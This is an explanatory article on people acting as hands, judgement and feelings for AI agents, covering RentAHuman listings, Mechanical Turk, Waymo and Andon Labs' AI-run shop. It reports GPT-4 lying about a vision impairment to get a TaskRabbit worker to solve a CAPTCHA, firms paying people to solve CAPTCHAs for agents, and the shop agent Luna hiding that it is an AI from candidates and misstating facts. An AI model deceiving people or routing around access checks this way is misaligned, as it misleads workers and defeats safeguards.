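# People as the hands, voice, judgement and feelings of AI systems

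## What it means for a person to act for an AI system

A human proxy is a person who provides an AI system with a body, a decision or a feeling that the system lacks or is not allowed to provide itself. In February 2026, for example, an automated system called GroundAssist advertised paid errands on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Seven of the listings were for jobs that involved phoning a public library and sending the answers, in a fixed format, to a web address, where software would accept them without human review.

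Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found these listings among the 303 that were public on the site on 20 February. They note that people can also post through automated channels, so a person may have been behind GroundAssist, and their data do not show whether anybody made the calls. People did complete other errands on the site. Earlier that month, a user of the social network X posted screenshots showing a job to hold up a sign, a photograph of the finished work and the $100 payment. ITC.ua's *ИИ впервые заплатил человеку*, a Russian-language news article, presented this as the first documented case of an AI agent paying a person for a physical task, though the evidence is the worker's own screenshots.

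A proxy does part of an AI system's work, for the system's task. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and then cooks dinner is just using a tool. A person can also appear to be a proxy without being one. In October 2026, a person was paid $70 to stand in a square in central Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler had posted the job to try out the platform. The job was not part of any AI system's task, and the person was working for Weiler.

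### What the person supplies

A proxy may contribute a body, judgement or feeling.

Embodiment covers movement, the senses and legal presence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on the crimes that AI agents could commit through hired people, argues that an agent that can hire someone gains all of that person's physical capabilities, such as driving a car, moving objects and meeting people face to face. The tasks it found on offer include taking a photograph, tasting a food product and attending a meeting.

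People also provide legal presence, though this is less obvious. ITC.ua's list of errands includes collecting a parcel from the US postal service and signing for it. The signature counts because someone is answerable for it, even though a robot arm could draw it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an AI agent has no legal identity. When an agent posts a task and a worker accepts, the contract therefore has to belong to someone else, whether the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account or the platform.

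Judgement covers approval, choice and evaluation. A person may approve a payment before an agent sends it, choose between two roofers, or mark an answer as good or bad. Some companies that sell AI personal assistants employ people for this, including Dazzle, run by former Yahoo chief executive Marissa Mayer. A Dazzle customer wanted a broken window repaired and a glass top for a table, among other jobs at home. The software mixed up the kinds of glass and began checking whether the table top might fit the window. The person assigned to the job noticed and took over. The story comes from Mayer, and Vesti.bg's Bulgarian article *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек* retells it from the American broadcaster CNBC.

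Emotional input covers warmth, preference and felt reaction. The front page of the marketplace RentAHuman, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises comparisons in which people choose between versions of a design so that the customer learns which one is preferred. A preference resembles a judgement, but nobody can check whether it is correct, as a colleague could if an evaluator marked a sum as wrong. The customer is paying to learn what the person likes. Warmth differs from both because the person gives it to someone rather than reporting it. For example, a care worker who sits with a patient while a program runs through its questions gives the patient company that the questions do not provide.

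A single errand can draw on all of this. To review a restaurant, a person has to go there, eat, enjoy the meal or not, and reach a verdict.

### Agents, deployers and loops

Many of the systems that use proxies are AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little step-by-step instruction. It works in a cycle: the model produces a next step, the surrounding software carries that step out with some tool, the result comes back, and the model produces another step in the light of it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, write the whole arrangement as

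S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, and H is the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory, tools, credentials and approval steps. E is the environment in which actions take effect, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. The notation is useful because it separates ability from permission. A model's strength doesn't determine how much authority it has, if any.

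U is roughly the deployer, the person or organisation that sets an AI system to work and on whose behalf it acts. The deployer need not operate the system. Zhu and Cai distinguish U from a human operator, who may approve, monitor or take over on the deployer's behalf. They also distinguish the people affected by the system's actions, who may not have agreed to anything.

Human proxies can occupy more than one of these positions. A clerk who approves an agent's payments works within the harness. From the model's side, a worker who phones a library is in the environment, and the model reaches that worker through a tool call, much as it would a database.

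Systems also differ in how much they depend on the person at a given moment. A human is in the loop when the system cannot proceed until a person acts, and on the loop when it proceeds unless a person stops it. An agent that drafts an email and waits for a click has a human in the loop. If the same agent sends its emails while its user watches the outbox, ready to stop it, the human is on the loop. If the user isn't paying attention, the email waits in the first case and goes out in the second.

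Waiting for a person can delay an AI system. During a power cut in San Francisco, driverless taxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars sometimes asked for a confirmation check, and the outage produced so many requests at once that some replies came late, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. This is Waymo's account, quoted in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026). With a human on the loop, the system does not have to wait, but the person helps only if they notice the problem in time and can still do something about it. Zhu and Cai warn that a person's intervention does not prove that the system is not an agent, nor does a takeover button prove that anyone has effective control.

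### Early history

People stood in for machines long before there were AI agents. Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing automaton, the Turk, to impress Empress Maria Theresa, and first showed it in 1770. It won most of its games, including one against Napoleon, because a chess master hid inside the cabinet and moved the pieces with levers and magnets. Its owners toured it for 84 years. Many spectators suspected a hoax, but the first full explanation appeared only in 1857, in an article by an owner's son.

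Researchers later turned the same trick into a research method. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden person simulates a machine that nobody has built yet, so that designers can watch how people would use it. The name goes back to work by John F. Kelley at Johns Hopkins University around 1980. In a well-known example published in 1983, John Gould and colleagues at IBM asked people to dictate letters to a "listening typewriter". Speech recognition was still too poor for dictation, so a typist in another room did the transcribing. In some versions the screen showed only words from a limited vocabulary, to imitate the weakness of a real recogniser. The researchers used the participants' reactions to judge whether an imperfect machine would be worth having. In roughly the same years, Stanley Milgram experimented with "cyranoids", people who spoke words that someone else sent to their earpiece.

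Amazon took the automaton's name for Mechanical Turk, an online service it launched in 2005 under the tagline "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Programmers could write software that sent out a small task at any hour, such as labelling an image or transcribing a recording, and collected a worker's answer, almost as if it had called a function. They did not know who would do the task. Amazon called these "Human Intelligence Tasks", and they generally paid a few cents each, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*.

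Mechanical Turk ran until 30 September 2026, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Mint cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland that found as many as 46 per cent of the service's workers used AI models to complete tasks. Some customers who paid for human judgement may well have received the output of a language model.

### Which way control runs

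In von Kempelen's cabinet, a hidden person directed the machine's movements. Today, a remote operator who steers a stuck robot around an obstacle does the same, without the secrecy.

Early in 2026 Reece Rogers, a writer for the magazine *Wired*, accepted a $110 job on the marketplace RentAHuman to deliver flowers to Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. The job turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI start-up, and Rogers ignored the follow-up message that evening. When he logged in the next day, he found ten messages from the AI agent in charge of the listing, some only half an hour apart, asking whether the flowers had arrived. More requests then came to his work email address, as Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts. The agent set and monitored the task, and the start-up deployed the agent. But the agent had less control over Rogers than a player has over a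 chess piece, because he could ignore its messages.

Control can also shift during a job. The Dazzle customer's request went first to the software, which looked for products and services. A person then checked what it had found, saw the confusion over the glass and took charge of the rest. The shift matters when something goes wrong, because the person may take over only after the software has made the choice that caused the trouble.

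### Why a deployer keeps a person in the system

The plainest reason for a person to act for an AI system is that the system cannot do the task itself. Waymo's taxis drive themselves but cannot close their own doors, so if a passenger leaves one ajar, the car cannot continue until somebody shuts it. Euronews' *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (2026) reports that Waymo and the food-delivery platform DoorDash confirmed a pilot programme in Atlanta, in which nearby delivery drivers receive an alert and can go and close the door. The drivers are needed only for this physical task, not for their judgement. Gioino describes one offer to a driver, which paid $6.25 at the start and another $5 on completion.

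A deployer may also keep a person in a task because nobody can yet show that the system does it reliably, even if the system already does it well. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use.

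Zhu and Cai find that research on agents provides stronger evidence for the spread of new ways to act than for reliable completion, recovery from errors or independent verification. They propose that deployers widen an agent's scope only where the evidence supports it. Dazzle's practice of having people check the software's recommendations is consistent with this proposal. Many of the recommendations may be sound, but a company that cannot tell in advance which ones contain mistakes, such as confusing a table with a window, has reason to pay someone to check them.

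A person may instead be needed for their authority, because law or morality can require a human to decide however well the machine performs. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that lets software refuse loans may therefore have to provide an employee who can reconsider the refusal. Many people would also want a judge, for moral reasons, to decide whether someone goes to prison, even if no law required it and a program's sentences were more consistent.

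Private rules can also require a person. Websites use CAPTCHA tests to keep automated systems out. According to Vesti.bg, Wajo, another company that builds AI assistants, employs people to solve them. The solver is human and so passes the test honestly, but the software then gets the access the test is meant to prevent.

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same job. Signing for a parcel requires someone physically present to sign, which is a question of capability, and someone accountable for the signature, which is a question of authority. One way to distinguish the reasons is to ask what would allow the deployer to do without the person. For the taxi door, the answer is a motor, and for Dazzle's checkers, it is a long enough record of sound recommendations. The bank could have both the machinery and the record and still need its employee, unless an exception applied or legislators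 changed the rule.

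## How AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world

Waymo could find people to close its taxi doors because DoorDash already had drivers nearby. An AI agent has a harder job when it needs a parcel collected in a city where its deployer knows nobody. It has to find a stranger, tell them what to do, check that they did it and pay them, all by exchanging data with other computers.

OpenAI described an early attempt by an AI to hire a person in its March 2023 report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit testing the model for dangerous abilities, had it message a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for errands, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. By the Center's later account, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the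 browser for the model.

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026. It looks like an ordinary freelance site, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), but unlike TaskRabbit's website, which is for people, it also has an interface for software.

### One hire, step by step

An agent can reach RentAHuman through its API or the Model Context Protocol. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program accepts from another in a fixed format. An agent's software can use the API to search for workers with a certain skill and get back a plain list instead of a web page. Requests that act for an account include a secret string, the API key, that identifies the account.

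The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents find and use outside tools, as Bump.sh's *MCP servers* explains. A service runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the available tools, describes each one and specifies the inputs it needs. The software around the model gives it this list, and the model can then call these tools like any others. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, a French news article, points out that the standard spares developers from writing a separate connection for every agent.

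RentAHuman's documentation for its MCP software includes an example in which an agent needs someone to fetch a package from a post office. The job takes about an hour and pays $35, and the worker must bring valid identification.

The agent first needs an account. It can register itself with a name and an email address, without human help, or request a code for its human operator to enter on the site. The software also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and derives the agent's ID from the public key. Posting under that ID requires the private key. But the keys do not show who holds them, and one operator can create several identities.

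Next, the agent posts the task, which the site calls a bounty, with a description and a price. The agent can request up to 500 people in one bounty. Workers apply, and the platform can notify the agent of each application. The agent reads the applications and accepts one. It can also search the profiles and offer the job directly to one person, without a public posting.

The platform uses escrow, so a third party holds the customer's payment until the work meets the agreed conditions. This makes it less likely that the worker goes unpaid or that the customer pays for work that isn't done. Clubic found that RentAHuman adds an 18 per cent fee to the customer's bill, so the customer would pay $41.30 for the post office errand and the worker would receive $35.

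When an agent with a standard account hires a particular person, the tool returns a link to a page where the agent's operator pays, so a human is involved at this step even if the agent did everything before it. Enterprise customers pay only after they confirm that the job is done. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile in a directory of APIs, also lists escrow payments in a digital currency and spending controls on wallets, so an agent with money in its wallet could perhaps complete a hire without a human involved in the payment.

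Other companies make this choice for the customer or leave it to them. GetterDone, a similar marketplace, requires the user to confirm every paid action and enforces spending caps. Sazabi's agent can connect to RentAHuman to fund escrow and release payments, but customers can switch the connection to read-only.

The worker picks up the package and sends proof, such as a photograph. RentAHuman advises customers to compare the proof with the task before they approve it. The agent may make this check instead. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a payment that goes out automatically once the agent's logic confirms success. If the requester does nothing, the escrow on a job for a named worker eventually pays out, two days after the deadline in RentAHuman's example. A dissatisfied requester can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator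 decides.

None of this protects a worker whom the requester has not yet accepted. When Mehta and Deshkumar tested this, one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application and paid nothing, but gained a follower. They also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no places filled, and they suggest that requesters exploit this weakness systematically. A single trial is weak evidence for that. Some of those requesters may have given up and closed their listings, or made a private arrangement with a worker.

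### The listings of February 2026

Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings from RentAHuman and sorted them by the first letters of each account's ID, which depend on how the account connects. People or programs had posted 204 through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. So 99 listings, or 32.7 per cent, came through the API or MCP, which are built for software.

The researchers call this a lower bound because a program can also operate a web browser and look like a website user. But people can post through the API and MCP too, so the number of listings that an AI agent posted on its own initiative could be well below 99.

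Some accounts look automated. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings under three names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. The GroundAssist listings about phoning a library gave a return address that only a program on the poster's own computer could reach.

The jobs varied. An account called Clawdia asked for someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and explained, "I need a body." The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10.

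Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse. Each read every listing independently, and then they discussed their disagreements. They sorted the suspect listings into six classes: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, information gathering, fake social media engagement, help with getting past login checks, and referral fraud. Information gathering was the largest, with 12 cases, but seven of those were the library calls. Clawdia's soft drink also counted as security-relevant. The class therefore includes errands that could be harmless, but the researchers worry about what someone could do with the same method.

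Several of the paper's counts do not agree with one another.

| Quantity | One figure in the paper | Another figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of abuse | 35, the sum of the six classes | 51, in the test of screening rules |
| Worker places filled | 0.8 per cent | 295 of 12,049, which is 2.4 per cent |
| Applications from workers | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Listings that require presence on site | 14, which is 4.6 per cent | 8.3 per cent, which would be about 25 |

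The figures for the number of listings, the channels and the prices are consistent throughout, and we can rely on them as a description of that day. The abuse count is much less certain. The researchers also wrote seven simple screening rules that caught 51 suspect listings with one false alarm, but they wrote them after labelling these same listings, so nobody knows how well the rules would work on new ones.

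Requesters filled 295 worker places, 194 of them in the nine partly filled listings. Leaving out those 194 gives 0.8 per cent, which may explain the lower figure. Both percentages are small partly because a few listings asked for hundreds of people to do the same thing online. Of the listings themselves, 39 had the status "assigned" and nine "partially filled", so roughly one in six had at least one worker. That is still a modest amount of hiring for a site that claimed 539,000 registered workers at the time.

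### How much proof a listing demands

Requesters who hire strangers over the internet usually cannot watch the work, so they ask for evidence in the listing. To provide it, workers may have to show their faces, reveal where they are or post from their own social media accounts. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, calls these demands "proof burden" and measures how common they are.

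He collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. After he removed promotional posts, offers of services and posts that contained no task, 779 remained. Two people read each listing and recorded which of 13 requirements it contained, and a third settled disagreements. Of the remaining listings, 48.5 per cent required action in the physical world, 37.1 per cent required a photograph, 30.9 per cent required proof of the worker's identity and only 10.7 per cent required proof of location.

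YeckehZaare also gave each listing a score from 0 to 5. We can write his rule as

score = min(5, b + m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

Here b is a base from 0 to 4, set by the most demanding requirement in the listing. No proof, or only an acknowledgement, gives 0, and a private written description of the work gives 1. A photograph or screenshot gives 2. Video, a public post, use of a personal account, or proof of a location or purchase gives 3. Proof of identity or repeated checks give 4, and so do certain combinations, such as a physical task that requires both location proof and a video.

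A listing gets one point for m₁ if it calls for more than one type of evidence, one for m₂ if it combines a physical task with any proof or monitoring, and one for m₃ if the worker has to post publicly or use an account. Any m whose condition isn't met is zero.

Pérez Colomé quotes a listing from Porto that offered €9 to someone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The video sets the base at 3, and m₁ is 0 because it is the only type of evidence. Walking in circles is a physical task with proof attached, so m₂ is 1. The quoted instructions mention no public post or account, so m₃ is 0. The total is 4.

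The score depends partly on the coder's judgement. If a coder decided that asking for a video of the city hall was also asking for proof of location, the base would rise to 4 and the listing would have two types of evidence. The sum would then be 6, which the rule caps at 5. If the listing asked for a photograph instead of a video, the score would be 3.

YeckehZaare calls a score of 4 or 5 "severe", and 438 listings, or 56.2 per cent, fell into that range. The two coders agreed 90.2 per cent of the time on whether a listing belonged there, which shows that they applied the rule fairly consistently but not that the rule measures hardship. YeckehZaare chose the points himself, and no workers have yet said whether they agree with them. The person in Porto may not have minded filming the square. The video may also have been the product the requester wanted, and the coding does not separate videos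 that are the job itself from videos required for another reason.

The individual requirements are more informative than the score. The 438 high-scoring listings contain 154 different combinations of requirements, and someone willing to photograph a shop might refuse to send an identity document.

AI agents don't clearly demand more proof than people do. In YeckehZaare's comparison, 58.3 per cent of the 72 listings whose requester was labelled "agent" or "bot" had a score of 4 or 5, compared with 55.9 per cent of the 676 labelled "human". One possible reason for the similarity is that neither an agent nor a person hiring someone in another country can go and look at the result.

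The two groups differed more in what they wanted done. Physical action appeared in 75.0 per cent of the agent-labelled listings and 44.7 per cent of the human-labelled ones. This fits the idea that agents mostly hire people for physical work. But the 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of the listings were research fieldwork, so a few busy requesters could have produced the gap. YeckehZaare does not consider any of these differences confirmed.

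### Whether agents already hire people at scale

The case that AI agents hire people for physical tasks rests mostly on RentAHuman's own numbers. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements. By December 2026, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles.

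People offer to work by creating a profile, which is free. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gives the site's early figures as more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand workers for every agent. The number of workers was hard to check. Two days after the launch, Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, could see only 83 profiles when the site claimed over 73,000.

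RentAHuman also had fewer jobs than its front page suggested. The page showed 12,049 "total bounties" on the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, and the 303 listings they found offered exactly 12,049 places between them. The site seems to have been counting places, so that one request for 500 followers appeared as 500 jobs. Semafor's figure probably comes from the same counter.

The revenue figure is also weak evidence of hiring. "Recurring" revenue usually means subscriptions, and Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI* describes RentAHuman selling workers a verified badge for $9.99 a month. About 2,000 subscribers would bring in $20,000 a month even if no agent hired anyone. Liteplo's claim includes no breakdown, so the money may have come from something other than badges.

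Reporters who looked for work on the site had little luck. According to Futurism, Rogers, the *Wired* writer, asked for $20 an hour and then $5, and no agent contacted him at either rate. He later accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he took a taxi to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was on his way, and the flyers weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days. Trisha Sengupta of the *Hindustan Times* applied to tell a requester what cheese tastes like and had not been hired when her article appeared. When Wilkins wrote about a $40 job to collect a package in San Francisco, it had 30 applicants and was still open after two days.

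These failed attempts all date from the site's first weeks, and there are too few of them to show how most workers fare. Some people have completed jobs since then, including the one in Porto. But the later data is not much more encouraging. Of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's May sample, requesters had already cancelled 404. He warns against reading these as failed jobs, since the public data doesn't show who did any work or was paid.

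Competing markets are smaller still. Human Pages charges agents 25 cents for each job offer they send, and RentHuman lets them hire Russian-speaking workers for a 20 per cent fee. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages. Another site, GoHireHumans, had none then and four by August.

In October 2026 Liteplo gave the Spanish newspaper El País a more modest account. "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents," he told Pérez Colomé. This fits the May sample, in which 87 per cent of the listings carried a "human" label. The labels are weak evidence by themselves, because requesters or platforms set them and nobody can verify them from public data. Liteplo's statement is more persuasive, because the company he founded promotes itself on agents doing the hiring, and he would have had good reason to say that agents posted most listings if they did.

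RentAHuman's public listings don't show all of its business. Its Y Combinator profile mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies, such as recordings of household chores. This could become a large source of work. But RentAHuman reserves its ongoing data-collection programmes for partners, and agents cannot create them through MCP. People in these programmes supply training data to a company rather than run errands for an agent.

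The data suggests that an AI agent can now handle most of a hire through software and that some requesters have used this, but it doesn't show that agents already hire people at scale. The main thing missing is demand, which could grow quickly because the accounts, payments and pool of willing workers are already there.

### What the worker cannot see

When GPT-4 wrote to the TaskRabbit worker, the worker asked whether it was a robot. Listings on RentAHuman carry a label that appears to answer this question, but it is unreliable, and workers could have learned almost nothing from it. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human". Mehta and Deshkumar say that these included all 99 from the software channels, although elsewhere they describe an automated account labelled "other".

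A worker can also make the opposite mistake and think an agent is in charge when people are. In March 2026 a bot called Klawfman offered to pay someone to release a lobster into the sea, and Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez did the job and filmed it underwater. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that the process was not strictly automated and that the bot had human handlers. The bot wrote that escrow had released the $270, but Alvarez said he had worked for two days and received nothing. The handlers blamed a possible problem with the site. It was hard to tell whether the bot or its handlers should sort this out.

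According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client that deploys an agent responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people it hires. This is of limited use to a worker who knows the client only by a display name that the client can change.

The purpose of a job can be just as hard to see. The listing for Rogers's flower delivery presented it as a gesture of thanks for Claude. According to ITC.ua's Russian-language article *Журналист два дня работал на ИИ с платформы RentAHuman*, the note meant to go with the flowers named an AI start-up that the listing had not mentioned. Rogers could read the note, but the person who walked in circles in Porto received no explanation. The video might have been for an artwork, a test of a camera system or somebody's amusement.

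On RentAHuman, a worker may know only what is in the listing. A courier rarely knows what is in a parcel either, but usually works for a firm that knows who the sender is and can refuse suspicious business. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how a requester could split a harmful plan into errands that each look innocent and give them to workers who never meet. They did not observe anyone doing this, but they warn that some workers on the site could unknowingly become accessories to fraud, which could expose them to criminal liability.

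One account, using the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant could pass parts of its work to people this way without the developer noticing, though they cannot rule out that a person posted the jobs.

Requesters can learn a lot about workers. Sengupta's registration form had fields for her name, location, skills and social media links, and in nearly a third of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample, requesters asked for proof of identity in addition to the worker's profile.

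Part of this imbalance would be easy to correct. RentAHuman's server already records whether each listing came through the website, the API or MCP, so the site could show this to workers, as Mehta and Deshkumar recommend. They also want the platform to make requesters pay or formally reject applicants before closing a job. It would be harder to ensure that workers know a job's purpose, because the platform could require requesters to state it but would have no simple way to check that they were telling the truth.

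## People who carry out an AI system's plans in shops and laboratories

In a shop, the same few people may carry out an AI agent's instructions for months and learn which ones are worth following. Most errands, by contrast, end before the worker learns much about who requested them.

Most of the public evidence on such arrangements comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses and publishes what goes wrong. Its first real-world test was Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *AI was given a 9-5 job for a month as an experiment* describes the first phase, in which Claude ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's office for a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could choose products and set prices but could not stock the shelves. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven similar machines,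 which people restocked for a fee when the agent requested it.

Claudius lost money at first. According to the news site Observer, it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's employees talk it into steep discounts. The two companies then updated the software and added more agents, including a merchandise designer called Clothius and a chief executive called Seymour Cash. The business eventually made a profit and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, but Anthropic found that the agents still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* that went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock.

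### Luna and Andon Market

In 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, at $7,500 a month. It put an agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and web access, Observer reports. Luna's task was to set up the shop and run it at a profit. Andon Market opened in April, with Luna running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August, some reports still named Sonnet 4.6, but TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article by The Decoder, named the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models in between, as its founders had told Observer that they would try new ones as they came out.

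Luna began hiring people before it had a shop to run. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a Ukrainian-language summary of a Bloomberg report. It also advertised for shop staff and interviewed candidates by phone and video call. According to RetailWire, a trade publication, the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and it then offered jobs to about half of the candidates.

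Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. One candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, because the camera was off, and Luna replied only then that it was an AI and had no face. When an Andon Labs employee asked about this, Luna answered that leading with its identity "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but if this one is right, Luna withheld the fact because it would have mattered to applicants.

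Luna hired two full-time workers. By August it had hired three people, including a part-timer who had been there from the start, according to Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine. Legally, all of them work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out what the worker is owed. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

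Luna gets information about the shop from security cameras, sales and stock records, emails, phone calls and messages from staff. It sends instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. It might react to the day's sales, change the schedule or ask a clerk to photograph a shelf. The clerk may not do the task, and Luna can learn the result only if the clerk reports it or a camera or record shows it.

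This leaves gaps that the staff have to fill. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine quoted by Slashdot, interviewed the clerk Felix Carson. In photographs of the shop floor, Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Anyone who had tried to pick it up would know it was fixed in place. Luna also asks Carson to check things in the back, and he sometimes ignores the request because that would leave the shop unattended. He told the magazine that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He still called Luna a "decent manager" because it is flexible when people need time off.

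Customers can run into the same problem. When a reporter from the local news site SFGate tried to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, Carson was at the counter but could not sell it. The reporter had to order from Luna through a telephone receiver, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. Carson could have completed the sale faster, so the shop was using software for a job that a person already did better.

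It is harder to establish how much Luna decides alone. Luna wrote Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* in the shop's first weeks, and claims there to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It describes asking staff or "the Board" to do physical tasks and to help with broken tools. The SFGate reporter got the opposite impression, that people have to rubber-stamp every decision. Neither account is a log of decisions, and Luna's statements about the shop are not always true. Moneywise reports that Luna explained in an NBC interview why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then admitted by email that the shop sells no tea.

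### Mistakes and losses

Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to the local news site SFist (2026). It then understaffed busy weekend hours and changed the schedule after talking to the team. It also ordered too many scented candles. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a *New York Times* reporter found candles "in all shapes, sizes and smells", four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.

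As of April, the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day in revenue to break even. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In May, Luna estimated monthly costs of roughly $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, a shortfall of at least $6,300 a month. The shop had still not made a profit by mid-August. In September, SFGate reported that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000.

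These figures show that the shop is failing at the goal Luna was given, but they don't show how much of this is Luna's fault. New shops often lose money, and no human manager ran a similar shop nearby for comparison. The founders did not expect the shop to make much money. Some visitors came because an AI ran the shop, which may have raised revenue at the start.

### The dismissal of August 2026

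One of Luna's workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. According to TechFeed's summary, the policy required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three fell within 30 days and had no excuse, Luna should have issued a formal warning then. Instead it formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, including one when the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

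*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), which draws on a post that Andon Labs published on 14 August, describes other problems besides lateness. The worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its answer, but the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion, the worker announced a trip to the store and Luna wrote "STOP", because nobody else was there to watch the shop. A human manager in the room could have stood in the doorway or taken over the till, but Luna could only send another message.

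A language model works on a limited amount of text at a time, and the surrounding software has to supply anything older from storage. Andon Labs says that the handbook Luna had written "disappeared from Luna's memory", yet Luna could consult it after the lab told it to look. The handbook was probably still in storage, but nothing had added it to the text Luna was working on when the worker came in late.

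Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that people prompted Luna more than once. From this article and the accounts from Stan, Barmann and Pirate Wires, we can tell which steps the agent took and which ones people took.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Writing the attendance policy | Luna |
| Noticing that Luna was not applying it | Andon Labs |
| Reviewing the policy and the worker's record | Luna, at the lab's request |
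| Recommending a formal warning | Luna |
| Pointing out that the worker had already had warnings, and prompting again | Andon Labs |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewing the recommendation | Andon Labs |
| Carrying out the dismissal | Andon Labs, after Luna advised a conversation |
| Proposing a replacement | Luna |

Stan and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both report that Luna itself had issued the earlier, escalating warnings and arranged extra training over several months. If so, it is strange that a person had to tell Luna about the warnings. Perhaps they had dropped out of its working memory along with the handbook, or were informal messages that it did not count.

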